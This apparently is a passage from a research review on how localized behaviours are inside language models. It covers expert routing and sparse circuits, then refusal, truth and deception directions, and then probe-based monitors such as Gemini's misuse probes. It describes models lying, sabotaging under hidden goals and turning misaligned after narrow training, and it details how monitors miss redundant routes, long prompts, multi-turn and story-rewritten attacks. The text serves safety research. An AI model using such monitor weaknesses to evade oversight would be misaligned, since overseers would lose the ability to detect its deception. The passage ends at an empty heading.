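Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) reach a different view of OLMoE in *RouterInterp*. For each expert in a late layer, they found the 20 sparse features that best predict whether the router will choose it. They sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with a single subject should have all 20 features in one group, while random features would fall into about 17 groups. The average was 10.8 groups per expert for OLMoE and 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b, so a typical expert handles a mixture of largely unrelated things. One group is a strict standard, though, because a broad subject such as medicine could fill several groups.

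Herbst and colleagues' labels describe what an expert does when its output is largest, whereas Lasy and colleagues tried to explain all the cases in which the router sends it tokens. An expert could have one conspicuous task and many minor ones. Lasy and colleagues also suggest why training would mix tasks within an expert. Developers usually train the model with a penalty for using some experts much more than others. If a batch of training text is mostly about mathematics, the penalty pushes the router to spread the mathematical tokens over all the experts.

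### Specialized neurons across expert boundaries

A neuron can specialize in a topic even if the expert that contains it does not. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, tested this in six models with chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. They scored each neuron by the total size of its contributions:

importance = ‖v‖ × √(Σ (p × a)²)

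Here v is the vector the neuron adds to the stream, a is its activation, and p is the weight the router gives the neuron's expert (zero when the expert does not run). The sum covers all the tokens of one kind of text.

Zhou and colleagues kept the top 6.25 percent of neurons in each layer for each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, depending on the model, and samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 percent. Random selections of the same size would share about 6 percent. When the same kind of content was presented as multiple-choice questions and as open-ended text, the two formats shared only 35 percent of these neurons on average.

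Zhou and colleagues examined how each topic's neurons are distributed across experts, excluding neurons shared by several kinds of text. For each kind, between 13 and 23 percent of the experts held more than their expected share of the remaining neurons, and together these experts contained 66 to 83 percent of them. The router also sent more of the matching text to these experts. An expert can therefore serve several topics and still contain more neurons for one than for the others, which would explain why some researchers find specialized experts and others don't.

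Part of this pattern follows from the scoring. If the router favours an expert for mathematics, every neuron in that expert scores higher on mathematical text. When Zhou and colleagues adjusted the scores for how often each expert runs, the correlation between a topic's neurons and its routing fell from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38.

Experts may be easier to match to topics in models that also process images. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) identifies medical, mathematical and remote-sensing experts from the words their outputs favour, and finds that each group is more active on data from its own field. This does not show how much ability in that field the model would lose without those experts.

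### Training with sparse weights

Developers can also train a model so that its functions end up in separate parts, which gives an idea of what strong localization looks like and of its drawbacks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for a function to spread over many of them.

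The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with everything else mean-ablated. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well. Removing a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

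One of them decides whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
2. At the end of the quoted text, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from there, which makes the model produce the matching mark.

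Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this error, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

When Gao and colleagues made a weight-sparse model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, it predicted code better and its circuits got smaller. The follow-up *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights have an understandable role on their own, which is far less common in ordinary models.

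A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect such models ever to match the most capable ones.

### Directing what each part learns

A less resource-intensive approach is to choose where a model stores a particular kind of knowledge. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a method that controls which parts of a network each piece of training data can change. If biology articles can change only certain neurons and heads, a developer can later delete those parts and, ideally, remove the knowledge of biology with them.

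Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia with a version of this method. Articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved parameters. The researchers switched off the reserved parameters for articles labelled as other subjects, so that the model would learn to work without them. Articles with no clear label could change all the parameters. In a smaller bilingual model, unlabelled text in the language to be removed still mostly changed the reserved parameters. The method can therefore tolerate some labelling mistakes that would undermine leaving the biology articles out of the training data.

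The Wikipedia model needed about 6 percent more computation to learn everything else equally well. After the deletion, it needed 92 million tokens of further training to match an ordinary model's knowledge of biology, compared with 13 million for a method that removes knowledge after training. In the bilingual models, less of the second language leaked into the other parameters as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

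Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, instead add a small removable module to every MLP block for each restricted topic. They measure performance with a *compute ratio*. A ratio of 0.94 means that the model predicts a kind of text as well as an ordinary model does after 94 percent of its training. In a small model trained on children's stories, the ratio was 0.94 for general stories and averaged 0.95 for topics whose modules were switched on. For one topic whose module was off, it was 0.61. Separate models trained without the restricted topics had similar ratios, 0.96 for general stories and 0.65 for that topic. In a further experiment with up to 20 topics, the ratio for general stories was lower, at about 0.88.

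Roland and colleagues also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using realistic subjects such as virology. As model size increased, removing a module reduced performance on the restricted subject more, while performance on other text still fell only slightly. Larger models can therefore keep functions separate when training enforces it, whether or not they would do so otherwise.

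The same idea can work with experts. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), training on hazardous text changes only a few designated experts and the router, while ordinary text cannot be routed to those experts. A developer can then delete the designated experts.

*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2025) splits the layers of an existing model into four experts, for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge, a division based on neuroscience. It first trains each expert on examples that match its function. Removing an expert mainly affected the abilities matching that function. The models did at least as well on reasoning tests as comparable models without specialized experts.

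### How large the tested models are

Very little of this evidence comes from models close in size to the most capable ones. Bair and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Venkatesh tested models with up to 7 billion. Chinchilla and the models Han and colleagues studied are larger, but the Chinchilla study covered only one kind of question, and Han and colleagues examined only MLP neurons at the last token.

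Most of the mixture-of-experts models had between 7 and 35 billion parameters, only a fraction of which are active for any one token. Herbst and colleagues did not have enough memory to test DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. They expect their findings to hold for it because it uses a similarly small share of its experts at a time. Outside researchers can't run such tests on most of the leading models because the developers do not release the weights.

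## How concentrated refusal, truth judgements and deception are

People who oversee a model care more about whether it will refuse a harmful request, takes a statement to be true, or is deceiving someone than about its grammar or arithmetic. Researchers have described all three behaviours as highly localized, but they mean different things by "localized". Some claim that a single direction in the residual stream represents the behaviour, others that a few components write that direction, and others that a few components determine whether the model acts on it. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, because hundreds of components can write to one direction, and a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply.

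### Refusal directions

The single-direction view of refusal goes back to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which calculated one direction per model by contrasting harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction mostly stopped chat models from refusing, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless requests too, so the paper concluded that the direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

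More than one direction can pass both tests. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for *cones*, which contain every positive combination of a few perpendicular directions. It found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions all control refusal in all the models it tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including refusals of requests that were harmful, too vague to answer, or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for two kinds of refusal typically had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Strengthening any of these directions made the model refuse harmful and harmless requests alike, and the choice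 of direction mainly affected how it phrased the refusal. This may be because the 11 kinds share a small core of sparse features, and each adds some of its own.

Removing a direction gave less uniform results. On a mixed test set, removing the direction for a single kind of refusal changed at most 14 percent of Gemma's refusals, while removing a direction calculated from all 11 kinds changed 81 percent. In Qwen 7B, removing a single-kind direction changed between 1 and 74 percent, depending on the kind. Joad and colleagues also write that refusals of harmful requests collapsed without the main safety direction, which seems inconsistent with their comparison, where removing it changed 2 to 14 percent of refusals.

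Recognizing harm is separate from refusing. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured a cosine of only 0.16 between the directions for harm and refusal in OpenAI's GPT-OSS. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar separation in a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which detects harm in its middle layers and produces the refusal in later ones. This helps explain how the model can recognize harm in several languages but refuse more reliably in some than in others.

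### Components that write the refusal direction

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) asked which attention and MLP blocks write the refusal direction in four models with 2 to 24 billion parameters. Intervening on the direction in only a selected 28 to 48 percent of the earlier blocks reproduced 88 to 101 percent of the effect of intervening on it in the whole residual stream.

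Siu and colleagues conclude that refusal is not diffuse, but this is much weaker localization than the five heads behind arithmetic. The selected sets contain 10 to 13 whole blocks, each with many heads or thousands of MLP neurons. On their own, the blocks left out reproduced less than 4 percent of the effect in two of the models, but 18 percent in Mistral Small and 35 percent in Qwen3 4B.

Claims about neurons are stronger. According to *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026), earlier studies show that less than 1 percent of a model's parameters are enough to suppress harmful content. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) treats this concentration as a weakness and proposes training that spreads safe behaviour over more neurons.

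Different small sets of weights can each be enough to change refusal. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) used two attribution methods to select rows of weights, each of which produces one number in a layer's output. Zeroing the rows selected by either method made models refuse prompts about hate and crime while still answering most harmless ones. Zeroing random rows in the same layers did not have this effect. Because the two methods selected largely different rows, Eswar and colleagues claim only that each set is sufficient and specific, not that it is necessary or unique. Zeroing these rows increased refusal, so they had presumably been suppressing it, and the experiment therefore reveals little about which units produce a refusal.

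The effects of ablation can also stop being specific to one function as more heads are removed. In models that process images as well as text, *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that a small group of heads had a large effect on safety, but ablating 64 of them severely damaged general abilities.

### Components that decide whether to refuse

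Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, used harmful requests and topics censored in China to look for the attention heads that turn recognition of a sensitive subject into a refusal. In three models, Frank found a "gate" head partway through the network and, in later layers, "amplifier" heads that strengthen its signal.

Each sensitive prompt had a harmless counterpart. An ordinary answer to the harmless prompt is less probable after the sensitive one, and Frank measured how much of this gap a single head accounts for. Necessity is the percentage by which the gap shrinks when the head's activation on the sensitive prompt is replaced with its activation on the harmless one. Sufficiency is the effect of the opposite replacement.

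| Model | Necessity of the gate (%) | Sufficiency of the gate (%) | Later heads that weaken without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 1.13 | 0.34 | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.37 | 3.31 | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.45 | 1.34 | 2 of 3 |

In nine more models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, the necessity of the selected head was between 1.0 and 4.7 percent. Frank screened these models more quickly and presents the selected heads only as candidates. Even in Qwen3 8B, Frank ran the replacement test on only 10 of the 1,152 heads, so others could matter as much as the gate.

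The effects are statistically reliable but small, and they barely affect what the models write. Human raters judged 33 responses from Phi-4-mini per condition. The intact model refused all 33 times, and it still refused 32 times after an intervention on the gate. Intervening on five or seven heads within one layer left 30 refusals, while intervening on ten heads across several layers left only 8. In Gemma, intervening on groups of heads reduced refusals from 30 out of 30 to 29, according to automatic scoring. With 33 responses per condition, the test could have missed a modest effect of the gate in Phi, but the gate clearly does not determine the response alone.

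Single heads may matter even less in larger models. Frank compared four pairs of models of different sizes from the same generation, using another measure of a head's influence. In every pair, the strongest head had a smaller effect in the larger model.

### Directions for truth

Truth judgements can look extremely concentrated, as with the one or two core MLP neurons that Ahmad and colleagues found. But a direction that separates true from false statements of one kind may not separate those of another kind.

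*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on plain factual statements. From layer 4 onwards, the probes classified these statements almost perfectly. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 misclassified nearly all of them, while those from the middle layers generalized well. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that some models have no consistent truth direction, and that whether a model has one is closely related to how capable it is.

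Researchers usually score such probes by *AUROC*, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example, such as a lie, above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and a score below 0.5 means the probe ranks the negative example higher more often than not.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that probes trained on Llama 3.3 70B with any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. The probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In *sycophantic* lying, the model changes its answer to agree with the user. In the other kind, the user asks the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement goes against the user's expectations.

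A probe trained on all kinds of truth together did well on all of them, so the model has a general truth direction that training on a single kind fails to find. However, the model may not use that direction much. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made it slightly worse.

Ying and colleagues also show that ordinary cosine similarity can be a poor guide to whether two probes detect the same thing. It explained 56 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, while a version that gives more weight to dimensions where activations vary more explained 98 percent. The cosines of about 0.5 between refusal directions are the ordinary kind, so they may understate or overstate how much those directions have in common in practice.

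### One direction for every kind of lie

Deception varies even more than truth. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes on Gemma 2 9B by having it state the same facts under instructions to be honest or dishonest. They tested the probes on ten datasets of deceptive and honest answers. The wording of the instructions explained 71 percent of the variation in the probes' scores, and the choice of layer explained 3 percent.

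A probe with standard instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this is an upper limit because the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results. Probes trained directly on a dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations contained information about the deception, but it was difficult to find one direction that worked for all of them.

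A probe can also respond to the wording of a lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examined cases in which a model falsely denies knowing an answer. A standard probe on Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.12, meaning it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Checking whether the reply denied any knowledge scored 0.916, because almost all the lies contained such a denial.

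Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared lies with honest denials that used the same sentence. Their three main directions, built from honest and deceptive role-play, did no better on Llama and Qwen than random directions can. A direction for whether the model knows an answer separated the lies from the honest denials clearly in two models, narrowly in a third, and not in the fourth.

More varied training data seems to help considerably. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 groups of tasks. In most transcripts, the conversation itself showed whether the model's statement was false. The probes also worked when the conversation didn't show this, such as when a model denied having a hidden goal. They scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of eight models trained to have such goals, and 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63 on the other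 three.

For most of the larger models, averaging simple linear probes from several layers detected sabotage nearly as well as probes that combine many layers and tokens in more complex ways. The exception was Kimi K3, where the average scored 0.89 and the two most complex kinds of probe scored 0.98. Many models may therefore represent deception almost linearly, but not necessarily along one direction, since the average uses a different direction in each layer.

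Whether a statement is a lie can also depend on the role a model is playing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to promote a company to business customers and to deny doing so. Their probe almost always classified this denial as false, but it flagged only 2 percent of the same denials to users of the free service, with whom the model behaved normally. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal of promoting the company when it is talking to free users.

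### Heads that serve several kinds of dishonesty

Lying on instruction seems to depend on few attention heads. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) found that intervening on 12 of a model's 1,024 heads reduced lying to the rate of ordinary errors, according to *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026).

Pandey tested whether models use the same attention heads for sycophancy as for judging whether statements are true. For each of twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, he or she made two lists, one of the heads whose output differed most between true and false statements, and one of the heads whose output differed most between correct and mistaken user opinions. In Llama 3.1 70B, each list contained 72 of the model's 5,120 heads. The median overlap between the two lists across models was 67 percent, whereas chance would produce about one shared head.

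Both lists, however, come from contrasting a true claim in the prompt with a false one, so the overlap mostly shows that the same heads respond to falsehoods. When Pandey compared sycophancy with lying on instruction in seven models, the median overlap was 36 percent. The same heads can also write different directions. Agreement with opinions that have no right answer involved many of the same heads, but they wrote a nearly perpendicular direction.

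In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the shared heads raised sycophantic agreement from 28 to 81 percent and left factual accuracy almost unchanged. The heads are therefore necessary for resisting a mistaken user, and fairly specific to that function. In the 70-billion-parameter models, patching the heads' activations still had a large effect, but mean ablation no longer showed that the heads were necessary. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, which would fit Frank's finding that single heads have weaker effects in larger models.

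*The Point of No Return* (2026) selected attention heads in one deception game and tested them in others. Patching activations from honest examples into these heads made a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 58 percent less likely to commit to deceiving, compared with 10 percent for random heads. The effect carried over to the other games. But more than half of the effect remained when the researchers shuffled which examples supplied the activations, so much of it did not depend on the model's particular situation.

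### Misalignment that spreads from narrow training

Further training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained on different examples developed similar directions for misaligned behaviour, with cosines above 0.8 in all but four layers. They did not claim that misalignment is one-dimensional. In one model, the vector that the new training wrote into the residual stream had a cosine of only 0.04 with the shared direction, so later parts of the network must convert that vector into the shared direction.

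The components may be partly shared too. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of Qwen2.5 3B on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. For each copy, they ranked 368 heads by how much each moved activations towards misalignment. The same three heads were in the top five for all three copies. They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those from the original model. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

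| Harmful training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads in the same layers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Finance | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

These are large effects for five heads, although much of the misalignment remained in the medical copy. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. All three copies also came from the same original model, and Haseeb and Tahir used the medical copy's answers to locate the heads, which could make the copies look more alike than they are.

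A direction found in the original model can still work after harmful fine-tuning. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. Steering it with an honesty direction from the original model lowered the rate to between 20.8 and 24.2 percent, depending on the method. The steered model also scored higher than the original on a separate honesty test, so the direction evidently still worked, but correcting honesty removed only about half of the misalignment.

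### Whether test prompts exaggerate the concentration

Many of these studies find a direction by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. This always produces one direction, however many the behaviour involves. Suppose half of the deceptive prompts in a test move the activations one unit along direction x, the other half move them one unit along a perpendicular direction y, and honest prompts leave them at zero. The difference between the averages points halfway between x and y, and a probe along it detects both kinds of deception. If the deceptive prompts include only the first kind, the difference points along x, and a probe along it doesn't detect the second kind.

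*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared lies that Llama 3.1 70B told on instruction with lies it told because a scenario gave it a reason to. The directions for the two kinds of lie had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. Probes trained on spontaneous lies were 98 percent accurate on instructed ones, averaged over lies and honest answers, while probes trained on instructed lies were 89 percent accurate on spontaneous ones. When the probes trained on instructed lies also had to name the type of deception, they recognized only 16 percent of spontaneous fabrications. Instructed lies are easier to collect, but they trained less accurate detectors.

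Refusal also depends on the setting. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) placed the same content in twelve kinds of task, such as replying to a message or labelling parts of speech. The task affected whether a model refused, and the refusal directions differed between tasks. In Frank's experiments, Qwen3 8B consistently refused only one of 15 political topics and refused 9 of 120 political prompts overall. Prompts chosen because they reliably trigger a refusal are therefore a small and unusual sample of the model's behaviour on the subject.

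Purpose-written prompts thus probably make these behaviours look more like single directions than they are in use. It is less clear whether such prompts also make the behaviours look concentrated in fewer components than they are. Frank and Pandey both relied on matched prompts. Like the minimal pairs in the reasoning experiments, these can miss heads that the model needs but that respond similarly to both prompts in a pair.

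Hollinsworth and colleagues provide the best evidence that artificial data can still be useful. Their probes, trained almost entirely on artificial transcripts, detected sabotage by AI agents during long tasks with an AUROC of up to 0.987. But the researchers had instructed those agents to pursue a hidden task, so the result does not show how well the probes would detect sabotage that a model undertakes on its own.

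## Monitoring methods that depend on localization

A monitor checks a running model and alerts the operator if it detects something such as a request for help with a cyberattack or an attempt by the model to deceive someone. Some monitors work only if a function is localized in particular units, while others do not depend on localization.

| What the monitor reads | What must be true for it to work |
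|---|---|
| Chosen heads, neurons or circuits | The behaviour needs those units, uses them on nearly every input, and still uses them after further training |
| Activations, through a probe | The property is readable at the layers and tokens the probe reads |
| Sparse features | The chosen features capture the whole property |
| Outputs or written reasoning | The behaviour leaves signs in the text or in the model's actions |

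### Watching particular heads and neurons

A monitor could track the "gate" heads that Frank linked to refusal, or a group of neurons that are active when a model lies. Such a monitor can miss cases if the model has redundant ways to produce the same behavior. Suppose a model can produce a deceptive answer by two routes, A and B, and the monitor tracks heads on route A. It catches 95 percent of the cases that use A and none of those that use B. If 20 percent of cases use B, the monitor catches 0.8 × 95 = 76 percent overall. If further training raises B's share to half, the monitor catches only 47.5 percent. A developer who keeps testing it on old examples that use route A will still measure 95 percent.

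A probe can avoid this problem if both routes write to the same direction later in the network. If the probe catches 90 percent of the cases from each route there, its overall detection rate stays at 90 percent when the share of cases using each route changes.

The circuits that Li and Subramani extracted would make poor monitors. A monitor built on a circuit of components would often react to unrelated tasks. Circuits of neurons are specific to their task, but they vary so much between examples that less than 2 percent of the neurons selected for each example recurred in at least three quarters of the task's examples. A monitor might still work if those few neurons carried most of the signal, as the 200 neurons for verb agreement seem to.

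Venkatesh is more optimistic about monitoring models with grouped query attention. In the Qwen2.5 models, the same heads mattered most for easy and hard facts. Venkatesh infers that a monitor built on such a circuit would behave consistently across inputs, but adds that developers must check this under their own conditions of use. Venkatesh also leaves open whether circuits for deception are as concentrated. In the two larger Qwen models, the heads that mattered most also seem to serve many tasks, so their activity might reveal little about any one behaviour.

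### Circuits that move during fine-tuning

Developers often train a model further after they have studied it. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked how this changes circuits in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They trained each model on a task such as arithmetic while also training it to preserve its performance on science questions, and they extracted the task's circuit repeatedly during training. Each circuit is made up of weight matrices, such as the one that computes an attention head's queries.

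*Circuit distance* adds up how much each connection's effect changed during training. If three connections have effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 before training and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 afterwards, the distance is 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.8. *Circuit stability* compares circuits extracted from two random samples of the same task's data. Stability is 1 if the connections rank in the same order in both. The table shows results for Mistral 7B, with distances on an arbitrary scale.

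| Task | Distance: attention / MLP | Stability: attention / MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.67 / 0.67 | 0.45 / 0.66 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 1.65 / 0.84 | 0.66 / 0.85 |
| Judging the sentiment of film reviews | 1.12 / 0.66 | 0.85 / 0.96 |
| Recalling facts (FEVER) | 1.15 / 0.46 | 0.88 / 0.95 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 0.89 / 0.95 | 0.68 / 0.85 |

The attention parts of the circuits usually changed more than the MLP parts, except when the model had to choose a pronoun. Circuits also changed when Chen and colleagues trained the model only on examples it already got right. Accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points in those runs, so the model did not just reorganize an intact skill.

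Some of this movement may be noise. Two samples of arithmetic problems gave attention circuits with a stability of only 0.45, so an arithmetic circuit can look quite different even when the model has not changed. The distances would be easier to interpret if compared with the distance between two circuits extracted from one unchanged model.

Chen and colleagues found stronger evidence by letting training change only 800 units, about a fifth of the total. Choosing units from the original arithmetic circuit worked no better than choosing 800 at random, but choosing them from a circuit extracted after an ordinary training run worked clearly better. The original circuit evidently missed many of the units that the trained model would rely on.

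Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a developer who picks attention heads to watch before fine-tuning may be watching the wrong ones afterwards, though the study did not test monitors. Circuits don't always move this much. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, cites a 2024 study in which the same components tracked which object has which property before and after fine-tuning, and fine-tuning strengthened their effect.

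### How a linear probe works

A *linear probe* converts an activation vector x, usually the residual stream at one layer, into a probability:

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the offset b. If x is (1.5, 0.5), w is (2, −1) and b is −1, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which σ converts to a probability of 0.82. The monitor raises an alarm when the probability exceeds a threshold the operator chooses.

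A linear probe's score depends only on the part of the activation x that lies along the probe's weight vector w, no matter which model components produced that part. But the property must be readable from the activation at the layer and token where the probe is applied.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions, which are trained further to act as assistants, whether a German text came from a person or an AI. Probes distinguished the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, often ranking human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Post-training made the answers worse on average. It had little effect on probes that read the tokens of the text, but probes at the position where the model answers transferred only partly.

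For each of two models, Laubrock copied activations between the versions from before and after a stage of post-training. From the middle layers onwards, the activations at the tokens after the text carried the change in the answers, and those at the text itself did not. A probe on the text can therefore keep working while the model changes how it uses the information, but it would be a poor guide to the model's answer.

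### Reusing a probe on a new version of the model

Tsatsos tested whether a probe for harmful requests still works on later versions of a model. The test used probes trained on four base models with XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which alarming words appear in both safe requests ("How can I kill a Python process?") and unsafe ones. Tsatsos then used each probe, without retraining, to classify prompts given to two successors of its base model, a chat model and a *distilled* model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.

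The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors. If that rotation were the only thing affecting the probe, a 30-degree turn would preserve cos 30°, or 87 percent, of the separation between the two classes. In the distilled models, where the direction turned by 31 to 35 degrees, the probes kept 88 to 98 percent. Part of the rotation was probably at right angles to w, which does not affect the score.

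The table shows AUROC on XSTest for each model, then the base model's AUROC on OR-Bench, an independent set of prompts. The last column gives the percentage of toxic OR-Bench prompts caught at a threshold that catches 90 percent of unsafe XSTest prompts.

| Base model | XSTest: base / distilled / chat | OR-Bench: base | Toxic prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 / 0.875 / 0.872 | 0.747 | 19 |
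| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 / 0.897 / 0.925 | 0.669 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 / 0.903 / 0.926 | 0.702 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 / 0.942 / 0.938 | 0.840 | 34 |

Changing the dataset affected AUROC a lot, while changing the model hardly affected it. AUROC depends only on how prompts are ranked, so it doesn't show whether a threshold set on one dataset works on another. If every score in the new dataset is lower, the ranking can be perfect while most harmful prompts fall below the old threshold.

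Thresholds can also fail when the model changes. At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of the OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. The same probes flagged 38 to 68 percent of these prompts on the distilled models.

The probes were partly responding to wording. On OR-Bench, a classifier given only the prompt text had an AUROC of 0.640, close to the Llama probe's 0.669. Tsatsos also cites *False Sense of Security*, a 2026 paper in which probes for malicious requests did no better than simple word counts, and both failed on new kinds of data.

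*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that truth probes transferred well between base and chat versions of a model. Across four sets of statements, probes trained on the base version of Mistral 7B were 89 to 99 percent accurate on the chat version, compared with 84 to 99 percent for probes trained on the chat version itself. Deception probes are less dependable because a direction that detects one kind of lie often misses another.

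*Reasoning Theater* (2026) tested whether probes trained on a general-knowledge test transfer to harder questions. The probes use a reasoning model's activations to select one of four answers, so guessing would be 25 percent accurate. On graduate-level science questions, they were 67.8 percent accurate for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.7 percent for GPT-OSS. Further training on 19 of the science questions added at most 0.2 points, but 19 questions are too few to tell whether more data would have helped.

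### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their main difficulty was long prompts. A simple linear probe scores every token and averages the scores:

f = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Suppose a prompt has a million tokens, and a probe scores the 100 tokens containing a harmful request at 10 each and the rest at −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. A probe that averages over every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result gives 10. But in a harmless prompt of the same length, a single high-scoring window is enough to trigger a false alarm, and there are many windows. One such probe flagged 82 percent of long harmless prompts.

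The researchers chose a compromise design that passes each activation through a small MLP, weights some tokens more than others within each ten-token window, and keeps the highest window score. They trained it only on short prompts because training on long ones took 22 times the resources. The table gives error rates in percent. The weighted error gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests.

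| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 13.6 | 8.6 |
| Selected probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

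The selected probe is roughly comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. It missed 26 percent of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, while Flash missed 14 percent. It also missed 42 percent of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, twice Flash's rate.

Kramár and colleagues used only the probe for the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8 percent to Flash. This combination had a lower error than either monitor alone, though the margins of error are wide. Google DeepMind has used these findings to deploy misuse probes in Gemini.

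### Anthropic's probes for Claude

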